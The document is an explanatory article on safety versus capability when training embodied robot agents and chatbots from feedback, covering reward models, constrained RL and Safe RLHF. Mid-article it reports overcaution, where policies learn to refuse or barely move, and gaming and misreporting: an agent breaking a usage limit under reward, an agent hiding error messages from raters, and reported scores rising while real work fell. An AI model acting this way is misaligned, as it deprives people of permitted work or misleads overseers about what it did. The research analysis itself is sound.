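# Safety and capability in embodied AI agents trained from feedback

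## What embodied agents are and how they learn from feedback

An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives a physical or simulated world and acts in it through a body, such as a robot arm, a wheeled base or a humanoid. It works in a loop. Cameras and joint sensors provide observations, a learned rule called the policy maps them to an action, and the action changes the world, which changes the next observations. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) ties success to these physical effects, so an agent asked to wash a cup fails if the cup is still dirty, even if it convincingly describes the cup as clean. Tool-using agents are closely related but act through software, for example by sending email or running code.

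Embodied agents can learn from several kinds of feedback. A person can steer a robot through a task, correct it midway, or pick the better of two attempts. A simulator or another AI model can score the result. A policy trained this way can follow instructions that nobody programmed it to follow. It can also do damage that the feedback didn't cover, and training it to avoid damage can make it slow, overly cautious or prone to refuse.

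For example, a person might tell a household agent, "Put the plates from the table in the sink," when the sink is full of water, a wine glass stands near the plates, and someone has left a phone on the top plate.

### Two designs

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers start from a vision-language model, which has already learned from web text and pictures, and train it further on robot data. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) count RT-2, from 2023, as the first VLA and say most recent ones have 3 to 7 billion parameters. The model's policy is written $\pi(A \mid o)$, the probability of doing $A$ after observing $o$. The observation $o$ contains the images, the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints, and $A$ is a "chunk" of several actions in a row. Chunks make motion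 smoother, but the robot carries out several actions based on a single observation.

The other design uses a general-purpose vision-language model as a planner. Gemini Robotics ER 2 is a current example. According to its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), it takes text, images, video and audio as input and outputs only text. Hansen and Xu (2026) explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that a developer declares the robot's skills as tools, and the model moves the robot by calling them in sequence. A skill can be a navigation function or an entire VLA. For the plates, a good sequence would be to pick up the phone, put it on the counter, then lift the top plate.

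Google DeepMind has built both designs since *Gemini Robotics* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) introduced them, and it now runs them together. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, the planner tracked the workflow while a VLA moved a humanoid's arms and hands. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* that the success rate was 96% and that the company did not disclose how many trials it ran or how long they lasted.

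The split matters for safety because a person or a program can read a planner's list of steps and spot one like "lower plate into water" before anything moves. A VLA that maps pixels straight to joint motions produces no such list unless its developers have trained it to write one.

### Imitation comes first

Robot training usually begins with demonstrations. An operator controls the robot remotely, clears the table many times, and the system records every observation and movement. Training then adjusts the policy to make the operator's movements more probable. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, give the quantity to minimise, known as the loss. For one recorded run of $n$ movements it comes to

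$$L = -\log p_1 - \log p_2 - \dots - \log p_n$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability the policy gives to the operator's first movement, $p_2$ is the probability it gives to the second, and so on, each given the instruction and everything observed up to that point. Training lowers the average of $L$ over all the demonstrations. A movement given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while one given 0.9 adds 0.11.

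Here, the policy learns safe behavior only from what the operators happened to do. If they always moved the phone first, the policy will tend to do the same, but if no demonstration included a phone, it has no example to copy. The loss also doesn't depend on a movement's consequences, so two equally improbable movements get the same penalty even if one is over bare table and the other is next to the wine glass.

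### Reinforcement learning from a task score

Imitation gives the robot a starting level of skill, and reinforcement learning then improves on it by trial and error. The robot attempts the task, receives a reward, and training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. *RL²-VLA* (2026) gives the usual objective, the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1} r^t$$

where $r^t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The simplest reward is 1 if the task ends in success and 0 otherwise.

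*Qwen-VLA* (2026) follows this order to train a model for both manipulation and navigation, with fine-tuning on examples and then reinforcement learning in simulation, where rewards are based on task success. Simulation is attractive because failed attempts don't damage real objects. Real robots can also learn through reinforcement learning. A method called RECAP combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections from experts who step in, and trains the policy on an estimate of how much better than expected each action turned out. Kadam and Parsa report that RECAP more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate on its hardest tasks, which included laundry folding and espresso making.

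In the table example, suppose the reward is 1 when both plates are in the sink. A run that puts the phone in the water along with the plates earns 1, and so does a run that moves the phone first. If $\gamma$ is below 1, the careful run has a slightly lower discounted return because it takes longer.

### Preferences, reward models and AI judges

One could add a term for wet phones, then one for toppled glasses, and go on for a long time. Preference feedback gets around writing the list. A person watches two attempts, A and B, and says which was better. From many such comparisons developers train a reward model, a network that gives any attempt a single number. The standard link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

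$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives 2.0 to attempt A, which moves the phone first, and 0.5 to attempt B, which soaks it. From the difference of 1.5, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 82% of the time. If the person chooses A, the training loss is $-\log 0.82$, or 0.20, and the scores barely change. If the person chooses B, the loss is 1.70 and training moves the two scores closer together. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. The 82% is a prediction of how reliably people pick A, not of how much worse B is, so a small scratch that everyone dislikes can produce a wider gap in scores than a serious danger that half the viewers miss.

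The reward model then replaces or supplements the task score in reinforcement learning. An AI judge can compare or score videos in place of a person, sometimes against written rules (a "robot constitution"). Such judges are quick and cheap, but they make mistakes. When Hansen and Xu had ER 2 sort video frames into five levels of task progress, it was right 57.4% of the time. They present this as a way to track progress while a robot works, not as a training reward, but a judge this noisy would pass its errors on to any policy trained on its scores. Li and colleagues list preference training for VLAs as recent work and name two obstacles that chatbots do not face: physical attempts are expensive to collect, and exploring unsafe behaviour has physical consequences.

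A reward model is only trustworthy for attempts that resemble the ones people compared. Push a policy hard enough and it may arrive at odd motions that score well for no good reason. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies behave identically and grows as they separate. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence. Suppose the robot has only the two behaviours above, and that after imitation it moves the phone first in 20% of attempts. The best policy under this objective weights each behaviour by its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the robot moves the phone first 53% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it does so practically always.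 The penalty applies to any change in behaviour, whether safe or dangerous, so a strong penalty also preserves the robot's initial bad habits.

### Measuring capability and safety

Capability usually means the task success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task, whether or not anything unsafe happened. Studies measure safety in various ways.

The harm rate is the share of attempts in which somebody gets hurt or something breaks. Simulated benchmarks more often report a violation rate, the share of attempts that break at least one safety rule, with or without damage. Cumulative cost adds up risk over a whole run. Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, define it as a weighted sum over hazards and time steps. With two types of hazard, excessive force and closeness to a hot surface, it is

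$$\text{cumulative cost} = w_{\text{force}}\, C_{\text{force}} + w_{\text{heat}}\, C_{\text{heat}}$$

where each $C$ is the cost of that hazard added up over every step of the run, and each $w$ is the weight that the designers give it. In their scheme cost begins to build inside a warning margin, before the robot breaks any hard limit. A robot that skims past a hot pan for ten seconds therefore runs up a cost even if it never touches the pan.

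The safe success rate combines the two sides. It is the share of attempts that succeed with no violation or harm. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStage*, write $S_i = 1$ if run $i$ succeeds and $V_i = 1$ if it contains a violation, which gives

$$SSR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i(1-V_i)$$

Four invented runs of one robot show how these measures can conflict. Policy A is fast and policy B is careful. Each second spent close to something fragile adds 1 to the run's cost, and breaking something counts as a violation.

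| Run | Policy | What happens | Task success | Cost | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Phone slides onto the table, plates reach the sink | Yes | 0 | No |
| 2 | A | Plates reach the sink, phone goes in with them | Yes | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | B | Moves the phone first, lingers beside the glass | Yes | 6 | No |
| 4 | B | Hesitates beside the glass, then gives up | No | 4 | No |

A has a higher task success rate than B (100% against 50%) and a lower average cost (1 against 5). B has a lower harm rate (0% against 50%), and they tie on safe success at 50%. If the designer adds 20 to the cost for a ruined phone, A's average cost rises to 11 and B's is now lower, even though nothing about the robot has changed.

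Experiments show a similar gap between completing tasks and completing them safely. Luo and colleagues ran four policies on 97 simulated tasks. The policies completed 33.74% of attempts but only 9.84% safely, so about 71% of the successes were unsafe. Because every task was designed to make the direct route dangerous, the 71% figure is a poor estimate for an ordinary kitchen. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) is more informative because it rescored existing benchmarks that test for task completion. Fifteen policies with tabletop success rates above 90% still had safety violations in 18–28% of episodes.

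Low violation rates can also be misleading. GR00T N1.7, an NVIDIA model, had the lowest violation rate of the four models in the *SafeStage* tasks about what a robot leaves behind, but it completed only about 11% of all attempts. It may have failed before reaching the dangerous part. Weak policies are not necessarily safe, though. In the tests by Lyu and colleagues, 54.4% of the weakest model's failures included a violation, compared with 28.8% for the strongest model, which also had a larger share of safe successes.

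### Physical and semantic hazards

Collision and force hazards can be measured in metres and newtons. A sensor or simulator can check the distance to a wine glass against a minimum, or the grip force against a maximum. Semantic hazards depend on what things are and mean. Putting a flat black object into a sink of clear liquid is harmful when the object is a phone and the liquid is water, even if nothing collides and the grip force is normal.

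The boundary is blurry. A safe distance from a hot pan can be specified as a number, but a person or system must first recognize that the pan is hot. Knowing the names of the objects isn't enough to judge safety either. Luo and colleagues note that putting a hammer in a bin with a fragile object can be safe or unsafe, depending on the path and where the hammer comes to rest. Some hazards come from the instruction itself, which may be dangerous to carry out or may not specify which object is meant.

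All of these are harder to handle in physical action than in text. A filter can hold back a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but it can't undo physical damage, such as a phone getting wet. There is also little time to react. RT-2 produced new actions one to three times a second, so a hand moving at half a metre per second would travel 17 to 50 centimetres between them. Newer models are faster, but as Li and colleagues point out, a correct decision can still be unsafe if it comes too late.

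Errors also build up. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. If each of 200 decisions were right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the robot would make no mistakes in only 13% of attempts. Real errors are not independent, because one mistake can make the next more likely. A slightly crooked grip makes the next movement harder, and soon the plate is at an angle that no operator demonstrated, with the phone sliding towards the edge.

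## Why training on feedback sets safety against capability

Suppose a robot has to carry a glass of water across a desk with an open laptop in the middle. The robot can carry the glass straight over the laptop, go around it, or refuse. The numbers below are invented.

| Choice | Task success | Water on the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 95% | 10% |
| Detour | 90% | 1% |
| Refuse | 0% | 0% |

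The detour succeeds less often because a longer carry gives the robot more chances to fail. No choice is best on both measures, so someone has to decide how many failed deliveries to accept to keep the laptop dry. When a robot learns from feedback, the feedback determines this tradeoff, often without anyone having thought about it.

### One score for two goals

Reinforcement learning increases a single number. If that number is task success, the direct route wins and the spills don't count at all. The usual repair is to subtract a penalty:

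$$\text{score} = \text{success} - w \times \text{harm}$$

The weight $w$ is the number of successful deliveries the designer would give up to prevent one spill. The direct route scores $0.95 - 0.10w$, the detour scores $0.90 - 0.01w$, and refusing to move the glass scores 0. The two routes tie when $0.05 = 0.09w$, so the direct route scores highest for any $w$ below about 0.56. The detour then scores highest until $w$ reaches 90, where its score falls to 0. Above 90, refusing scores highest.

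The range from 0.56 to 90 is wide, but one weight usually has to cover many kinds of harm. Suppose the designer picks $w = 50$ with laptops in mind, and the same "spill" label also covers drips on a tablecloth. If every route succeeds 90% of the time and drips 3% of the time, carrying the water scores $0.90 - 1.50 = -0.60$, so the robot does not serve water at dinner.

Without a penalty for breaking rules, training can teach an agent to break them. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a small language model to complete computing jobs with the help of an external service. The instructions limited the number of service calls, but extra calls produced more genuine output. The reward measured that output accurately and ignored the limit. After training on this reward, the agent broke the limit in 75.0% of attempts, up from 27.1% before training, and the share of the job it completed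 rose from 67.5% to 90.8%.

Shen then subtracted a fixed penalty from every run that broke a rule. For the best compliant run to win, the penalty has to be larger than the reward that rule-breaking adds:

$$w > V_{\text{break}} - V_{\text{comply}}$$

$V_{\text{break}}$ is the highest reward a run can earn if it breaks the rule, and $V_{\text{comply}}$ is the highest it can earn if it keeps the rule. The same reasoning applies to the water example, but the direct route there adds only 9 percentage points of harm, so the 0.05 gain in success has to be divided by 0.09. With a penalty of 1, violations fell to 8.3%. None of the remaining violations earned more than the best compliant run could, so they look more like mistakes than shortcuts that training had rewarded.

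Another weakness of a single score for a whole run is that success depends on how the run ends, while safety may depend on one or two moments in the middle. *SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should wipe a dirty plate before putting a peach on it. A safe run and an unsafe run differ at that step but usually also in many irrelevant ways, and training on the comparison spreads the training signal across all these differences. On a set of simulated household tasks, training on preferences between whole runs left the success rate at 65.6% and reduced the safe success rate from 3.1% to zero. Comparing two actions at the same decision point instead raised safe success to 28.1% and lowered overall success to 59.4%.

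### A limit on average harm

Instead of choosing a weight, a designer can choose how much harm to allow. Say the limit is a 5% chance of a spill, averaged over all runs. The direct route is over the limit, and the detour leaves most of it unused, so the best policy mixes them. If the robot takes the direct route in a fraction $p$ of runs, then

$$0.10p + 0.01(1-p) = 0.05$$

which gives $p \approx 0.44$. The robot goes over the laptop about 44% of the time and succeeds in about 92.2% of runs.

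This is a small constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard description of a reinforcement learning problem. It consists of the situations an agent can be in, the actions it can take, the probability of each next situation given the current one and the action, and a reward. The constrained version adds a cost and a limit $d$ on its average:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

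$J_R$ is the expected total reward of a run under policy $\pi$, and $J_C$ is the expected total cost. In the example, $J_R$ is the success rate, $J_C$ is the spill rate, and $d$ is 0.05.

Most training algorithms are built to increase one number, so they turn the constrained problem back into a single score called the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

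The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which can't go below zero, plays the same role as $w$, but the algorithm adjusts its value during training. It improves the policy for the current $\lambda$, measures the average cost, then raises $\lambda$ if the cost is over the limit and lowers it if the cost is under. Starting from $\lambda = 0$, the robot takes the direct route and spills 10% of the time, so $\lambda$ rises. Once $\lambda$ passes 0.56, the detour scores higher, spills drop to 1%, and $\lambda$ falls again. The solution is at $\lambda \approx 0.56$, where the two routes score the same and the robot mixes them so that it spills 5% of the time. In real training, $\lambda$ can keep swinging around that point. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, list these oscillations among the known weaknesses of the method, which an earlier system, SafeVLA, applied to robot policies.

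The multiplier measures how much success the robot loses when the safety limit is tightened slightly. Raising the limit from 5% to 6% would increase the success rate by about 0.56 percentage points. The multiplier depends heavily on the limit. At 0.5%, the robot has to refuse half the time and take the detour the other half, which gives 45% success and a multiplier of 90. Above 10%, the direct route is always allowed and the multiplier is zero.

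The trade-off curve plots the best possible success rate against the harm rate. For policies on this curve, improving either safety or success means losing some of the other. Here the curve climbs steeply from refusal (0% harm, 0% success) to the detour (1%, 90%), then gently to the direct route (10%, 95%). The multiplier is the slope of the curve. With these numbers, switching from the direct route to the detour reduces harm by nine percentage points and success by five, while eliminating the last percentage point of harm reduces success by 90.

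A policy can meet an average limit and still exceed it on individual runs. Over 1,000 runs, the best policy under the 5% limit causes about 50 spills, and about 44 of them happen on the direct route, where the risk is twice the limit. A policy that always went over the laptop in 44% of homes and never did so in the others would also comply, although people in the first group would face twice the limit on every run. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) began with the stricter rule that every chatbot answer must be harmless, but moved to an average limit because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee the stricter rule.

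The gap shows up in simulated driving. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained cars with a standard Lagrangian algorithm and an average cost limit of 25 per episode. In a task with puddles and a moving obstacle, 13.2% of test episodes had a cost above 100, four times the limit. On the busiest of three road settings, 31.6% did. Those episodes alone were enough to push the average above 25, so the trained policies missed even the average limit on those roads.

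### Judges notice completion more easily than danger

So far we have assumed that somebody recorded the spill. But the feedback often comes from an AI judge watching video, and these judges are much better at recognising progress than danger.

In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested whether three robot reward models ranked pairs of attempts by real robots in the same order as human evaluators who had watched the same robots. The models agreed with people 72–77% of the time on picking up and placing objects, but only 52–62% of the time on tool use, where guessing would give 50%. In one of the team's recordings, a robot had to lift a lid off a bowl with both hands and put it down without touching the bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards.

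The way developers build these models helps explain this. One of the three, ReWind, learns to predict how far through a successful demonstration each video frame comes. It also trains on artificial failures made by altering successful runs, but these look little like a robot's real accidents. A frame in which the lid is nearly on the table therefore looks like the end of a good run, whatever happened to the bowl. Li and colleagues argue more generally that superficial signs of progress in the training signal can lead to systematic failures.

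General-purpose models make similar mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a predecessor of the ER 2 planner, gave full marks to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it in the air above the towel. The model also gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer correctly.

Near misses are even harder to judge. According to *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), current models can recognise contact when a wall completely fills the robot's arm camera view, but struggle when something partly blocks the view or when they have to infer contact from the geometry. They also treat a nearby person as a danger even when the robot is moving away. A model used as a judge can therefore miss a real hazard and also penalise a harmless movement.

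Some violations are also very short. In the simulated tabletop tasks of *SafeVLA-Bench*, the typical breach of a force limit lasted a single control step, which a judge that samples a few frames per second would probably miss. If the robot swings the glass a centimetre above the keyboard without spilling, there is no visible harm, so the run earns the same reward as a careful one.

The people in the study by Tian and colleagues caught the failures using ordinary video, so human raters aren't to blame for all of this. People have trouble when they never see the evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses an agent that installs software while a person judges it from the log. Under some conditions, training on that person's ratings selects a policy that discards the error messages. The paper proves mathematically that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often it does. Shen observed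 something similar in a second set of tasks, where the reward depended on reports about a software repair. Training drove the reported score towards its maximum while the actual repair work declined.

### Rare harms and dangerous practice

A good judge still can't learn from an accident that isn't in the data. Suppose a robot causes a serious harm once in every 1,000 runs, and developers collect 500 labelled runs. The chance that the harm appears in none of them is

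$$(1 - 0.001)^{500} \approx 0.61$$

The dataset has about a 61% chance of containing no example of the harm. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require about 3,000 runs.

Reinforcement learning has the same problem at every update. Suppose a shortcut raises the success rate by 5 percentage points but causes one serious accident per 1,000 runs. If each update uses 100 runs, about 90% of updates contain no accident and reflect only the shortcut's benefit. The accident penalty has to be at least 50 to make the shortcut unattractive on average, but then an occasional run scores about −49 while the rest of its batch scores 0 or 1, which makes training unstable.

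Developers make the shortage worse by discarding failures. Tian and colleagues point out that robot datasets usually leave out bad demonstrations because imitation learning needs good ones. To test whether failure data would help, they showed one of the three reward models examples of failures before asking it for a score. Written descriptions of the failures made little difference. Adding videos improved the model's agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding moment-by-moment scores for a failed run improved it by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. This suggests that the model could detect the problems once it had examples to compare them with. But the team tested only this model, and took the failure descriptions from the same tasks they tested on, so the gain on unfamiliar tasks may be smaller.

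The obvious way to collect more data on failures is to let the robot fail. A robot that learns by trial has to take the direct route to discover that it causes a spill 10% of the time, and 100 trials would soak about ten laptops. With 20 trials, there is still a 12% chance that the robot sees no spills and the direct route looks perfect. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), safety changes the learning problem itself, partly because a violation may be unacceptable during training even if the finished policy would avoid it.

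In simulation, accidents happen in software instead of the physical world, but some realism is lost. The simulator behind *SafeVLA-Bench* computes contact once per step, which smooths out short, sharp impacts, and the benchmark can't score real liquid spills without extra signals. Another problem is that as a policy becomes safer, its new attempts contain fewer unsafe moments to learn from. Tayal and Nambi therefore store old attempts and continue to train their safety estimator on them.

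### Doing nothing scores as safe

A robot that refuses to carry the water can't spill it on the laptop. Refusing is also easy to learn because it avoids the penalty in every task, while the robot has to work out a good detour for each new desk. If the penalty is heavy, the robot may learn to refuse long before it learns to take the detour. The result is over-caution, which means refusing, stopping or slowing down when the robot could have done the task safely.

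Tetteh and Fleming found a clear case of this conflict on a simulated race track with 200 barriers. None of their policies completed any of the track's seven stages in 1,000 test episodes. Across six groups of policies, the average cost had a correlation of 0.978 with the distance travelled, so the "safest" cars were mostly the ones that had barely moved. Two of the groups account for much of that correlation. Distance doesn't explain all of the variation in cost, because the other four groups travelled about the same short distance but their costs differed by a factor of 2.5.

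In the busiest road setting, the same researchers added a reward bonus based on an image model's score for how desirable each scene looked. The share of episodes with very high cost fell from 31.6% to 19.4%, while the share with no cost and little reward rose from 5.2% to 28.6%. Some of the apparent gain in safety may therefore come from cars that did less.

Tayal and Nambi argue that this bias is built into the usual Lagrangian method, because it applies the penalty throughout the task, even where nothing can go wrong. They expect the effect to be worst in long tasks.

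A robot can safely do nothing only before it starts a task. Stopping partway through can create a hazard, such as when the robot is holding a glass of water over a laptop.

### When safety and capability improve together

The trade-off curve describes the best available policies, and many robots' policies are far below it. For example, a robot that delivers the water 80% of the time and spills on the laptop 8% of the time could improve both numbers by switching to the detour. A policy below the curve can become safer and more capable at the same time, and the two goals conflict only once it reaches the curve.

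The curve can also move. Suppose a better depth sensor lets the robot carry the glass past the laptop with 97% success and a 0.5% chance of a spill. This beats both old routes on both measures. The 5% limit no longer restricts the choice of route, so the multiplier falls to zero.

Some evidence suggests that better perception helps in this way. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) found that models predicted unsafe situations better when they also received odometry (the robot's record of its own movement) and LiDAR (distances measured with a laser). Adding past observations helped only in some settings. The study did not measure how much safer or faster a robot would become by using these predictions.

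Shen's agents show that training can improve both safety and capability, but that the two can also conflict. The agent trained with a penalty broke the limit less often than the untrained model (8.3% against 27.1%) and did slightly more work (0.689 against 0.675). When Shen gave it permission to use more of the service, its work rose to 0.965, against 0.834 for the untrained model. So the starting model had room to improve in both safety and capability. The agent trained without a penalty still did more work under the tight limit, 0.908, but much of that came from breaking the limit. Safety and capability do conflict there, because training cannot raise the limit.

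*SafeVLA-Bench* includes a similar test in robotics. It starts with a policy that succeeded in 99.5% of attempts on one group of tabletop tasks, then uses pairs of successful attempts, one safe and one unsafe, to train the policy to prefer the safe one. Averaged over three training runs, the share of attempts without a violation rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, and success fell to 98.7%. With 200 test episodes, that is fewer than two extra failures per run. The best run improved on both measures, with 94.5% of attempts safe and 100% successful.

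Comparisons between existing robot models also give little evidence that greater capability requires less safety. Among five models that *SafeVLA-Bench* tested on simulated kitchen tasks, success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, while the share of runs without a violation stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%. The more capable models were therefore about as safe per run as the weaker ones. They had more unsafe successes because they succeeded more often, but for each model, between 45.5% and 47.5% of successes were unsafe. In the benchmark's other 18,000 runs, most of them on tabletop tasks, 58% of failed runs contained a violation, compared with 22% of successful ones, which makes sense if the same clumsiness causes both failures and violations.

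*Safactory* (2026) reports that more capable models tended to be less safe in its desktop software tasks. In its tests of embodied agents, all the models scored low on both safety and capability, which suggests that they were still far from the point where improving one requires giving up some of the other.

In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every policy broke a safety rule. The task may be impossible without touching something else, or the rule may be too strict for that drawer, and more training won't resolve which is true.

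### Helpfulness and harmlessness in early chatbot training

Much of the current thinking about this tension comes from work on chatbots, particularly *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The team, at the AI company Anthropic, collected two sets of human preferences. For helpfulness, people asked the model for assistance and chose the better of two answers. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke it into bad behaviour, such as planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful answer, which the model was then trained to avoid.

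The team trained preference models, which are reward models for text, on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data. A model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the harmless answer, as did a model trained only on harmlessness at picking the helpful one. Scoring below chance means that the model had learned to systematically prefer the wrong answer. For example, a model that has learned only that detailed, cooperative answers are good will rate a detailed plan for a robbery above a refusal.

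Mixing the helpfulness and harmlessness data largely solved this problem, especially for large models. When the researchers made the harmlessness data count ten times as much, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter model but only 1.5% in a 52-billion-parameter one. They attribute the difference to larger models being better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones, which lets them apply a different standard to each.

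The conflict returned when the team used these scores for reinforcement learning. Some early chatbots recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The team concluded that training had put too much weight on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness, because "I can't answer that" scores well on harmful requests and is easy to learn. The data collection contributed to this because people had marked the worse answer to each harmful request, which produced many examples of what to avoid and few of excellent answers. The team partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training, and the final models were very helpful and much less harmful than models trained for helpfulness alone.

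Since then, researchers have changed where the safety feedback comes from and what it compares. *Constitutional AI* (2022), the follow-up study, started with models trained only to be helpful and used AI feedback to make them harmless. Dai and colleagues had people rate helpfulness and harm separately. The robot experiment in *SafeVLA-Bench* goes further in one respect by pairing only attempts that complete the task. A policy can't win such a comparison by doing nothing, which was an easy way for the early chatbots to win.

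Bai and colleagues found that larger models had an advantage in judging text. It is less clear whether they still have it when they act as agents. In Shen's main experiments, agents learned to break rules while carrying out tasks, but these experiments used a single model with 4 billion parameters. Shen leaves open whether the effect grows or shrinks with model size.

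## Separating helpfulness from harm in language-model training

Someone who picks the better of two chatbot answers has to weigh helpfulness against harm, and the label doesn't record how they did it. In Safe RLHF (safe reinforcement learning from human feedback), people judge the two separately and the training algorithm weighs them. Dai and colleagues at Peking University developed the method in 2023, and SafeVLA later applied the same approach to robots.

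### Separate labels

The labels came from a sister project, *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which took provocative questions from existing collections and had a small chatbot, Alpaca-7B, answer each one several times. Annotators checked every question-and-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A clear recipe for methamphetamine would rank high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness.

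The larger version of the dataset has 333,963 safety labels on 99,734 distinct pairs, plus 361,903 comparisons for each of the two rankings. Annotators agreed with each other more often on whether a pair was safe (81.68% of the time) than on which of two answers was less harmful (60.91%).

Dai and colleagues tested whether it helps to ask annotators about helpfulness and safety separately. Agreement was 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety, compared with 61.65% when annotators gave a single overall preference. Training on the overall preferences made the chatbot more helpful but reduced harm much less than Safe RLHF did.

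### A reward model and a cost model

The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model $R$ with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, $-\log \sigma(R_{\text{better}} - R_{\text{worse}})$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$.

The harm comparisons train a cost model $C$, which gives higher numbers to more harmful answers. Its loss has two extra terms:

$$L_C = -\log \sigma(C_1 - C_2) - \log \sigma(s_1 C_1) - \log \sigma(s_2 C_2)$$

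$C_1$ is the cost of the more harmful answer and $C_2$ is the cost of the less harmful one. Each answer's $s$ is $+1$ if annotators labelled it harmful and $-1$ if they labelled it harmless.

The extra terms make zero the boundary between harmful and harmless answers. Suppose the cost model assigns 2 to a harmful answer and −1 to a harmless one. The comparison term is then 0.05, and the terms for the harmful and harmless answers are 0.13 and 0.31. If the costs were 5 and 2 instead, the comparison term would still be 0.05, but the harmless answer would be above zero, and its term would rise to 2.13. Training therefore pushes the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. A limit on average cost needs this fixed point, because adding a constant to every cost would not change the comparison term.

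### Adjusting the price of harm

Safe RLHF then applies the Lagrangian method from the water example, with these two models supplying the reward and the cost. After each batch of answers, training makes those with a high $R - \lambda C$ more likely, and the algorithm then updates the multiplier $\lambda$, the price of harm:

$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda_{\text{old}} + \alpha\, \lambda_{\text{old}}\,(\text{average cost} - \text{limit})$$

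The step size $\alpha$ controls how fast the price moves, and working with the logarithm keeps $\lambda$ above zero.

In their last round of training, Dai and colleagues started with $\lambda = 1$, $\alpha = 0.04$ and a limit of −3 on the average cost, which requires the average answer to be well on the safe side. Suppose the first batch has an average cost of 2, which is 5 over the limit. Then $\ln \lambda$ rises from 0 to 0.20, and $\lambda$ rises to 1.22. If the chatbot then gives safer answers and the average cost drops to −4, which is 1 under the limit, $\ln \lambda$ falls by $0.04 \times 1.22 \times 1 \approx 0.05$, and $\lambda$ falls to 1.16. The algorithm also divides the combined training signal by $1+\lambda$, so the weight on cost goes from 50% up to 55% and then down to 54%.

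### Results from three rounds

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B trained on 52,000 examples to follow instructions. In each of three rounds, they collected and labelled new answers, trained new reward and cost models, and ran the reinforcement learning again. Before the second and third rounds, they tried to provoke the latest chatbot into harmful answers and added the successful prompts to the training set.

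The share of answers to the test prompts that human annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the chatbot's Elo rating (a score computed from wins and losses, as in chess) rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. Those gains imply that the final chatbot would beat Alpaca in about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

Alpaca was far below the trade-off curve, so it had much room to improve on both measures. Comparing Safe RLHF with a fixed weight on harm is a better test. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one measure at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF's adjustable multiplier. The team ran this comparison only with Alpaca and used GPT-4 as the judge.

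### Safe answers can pay for unsafe ones

The main objection to Safe RLHF is that it limits only the average cost across answers. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two answers with costs of −10 and 5. Their average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0 even though the second answer is harmful. The paper calls this "safety compensation".

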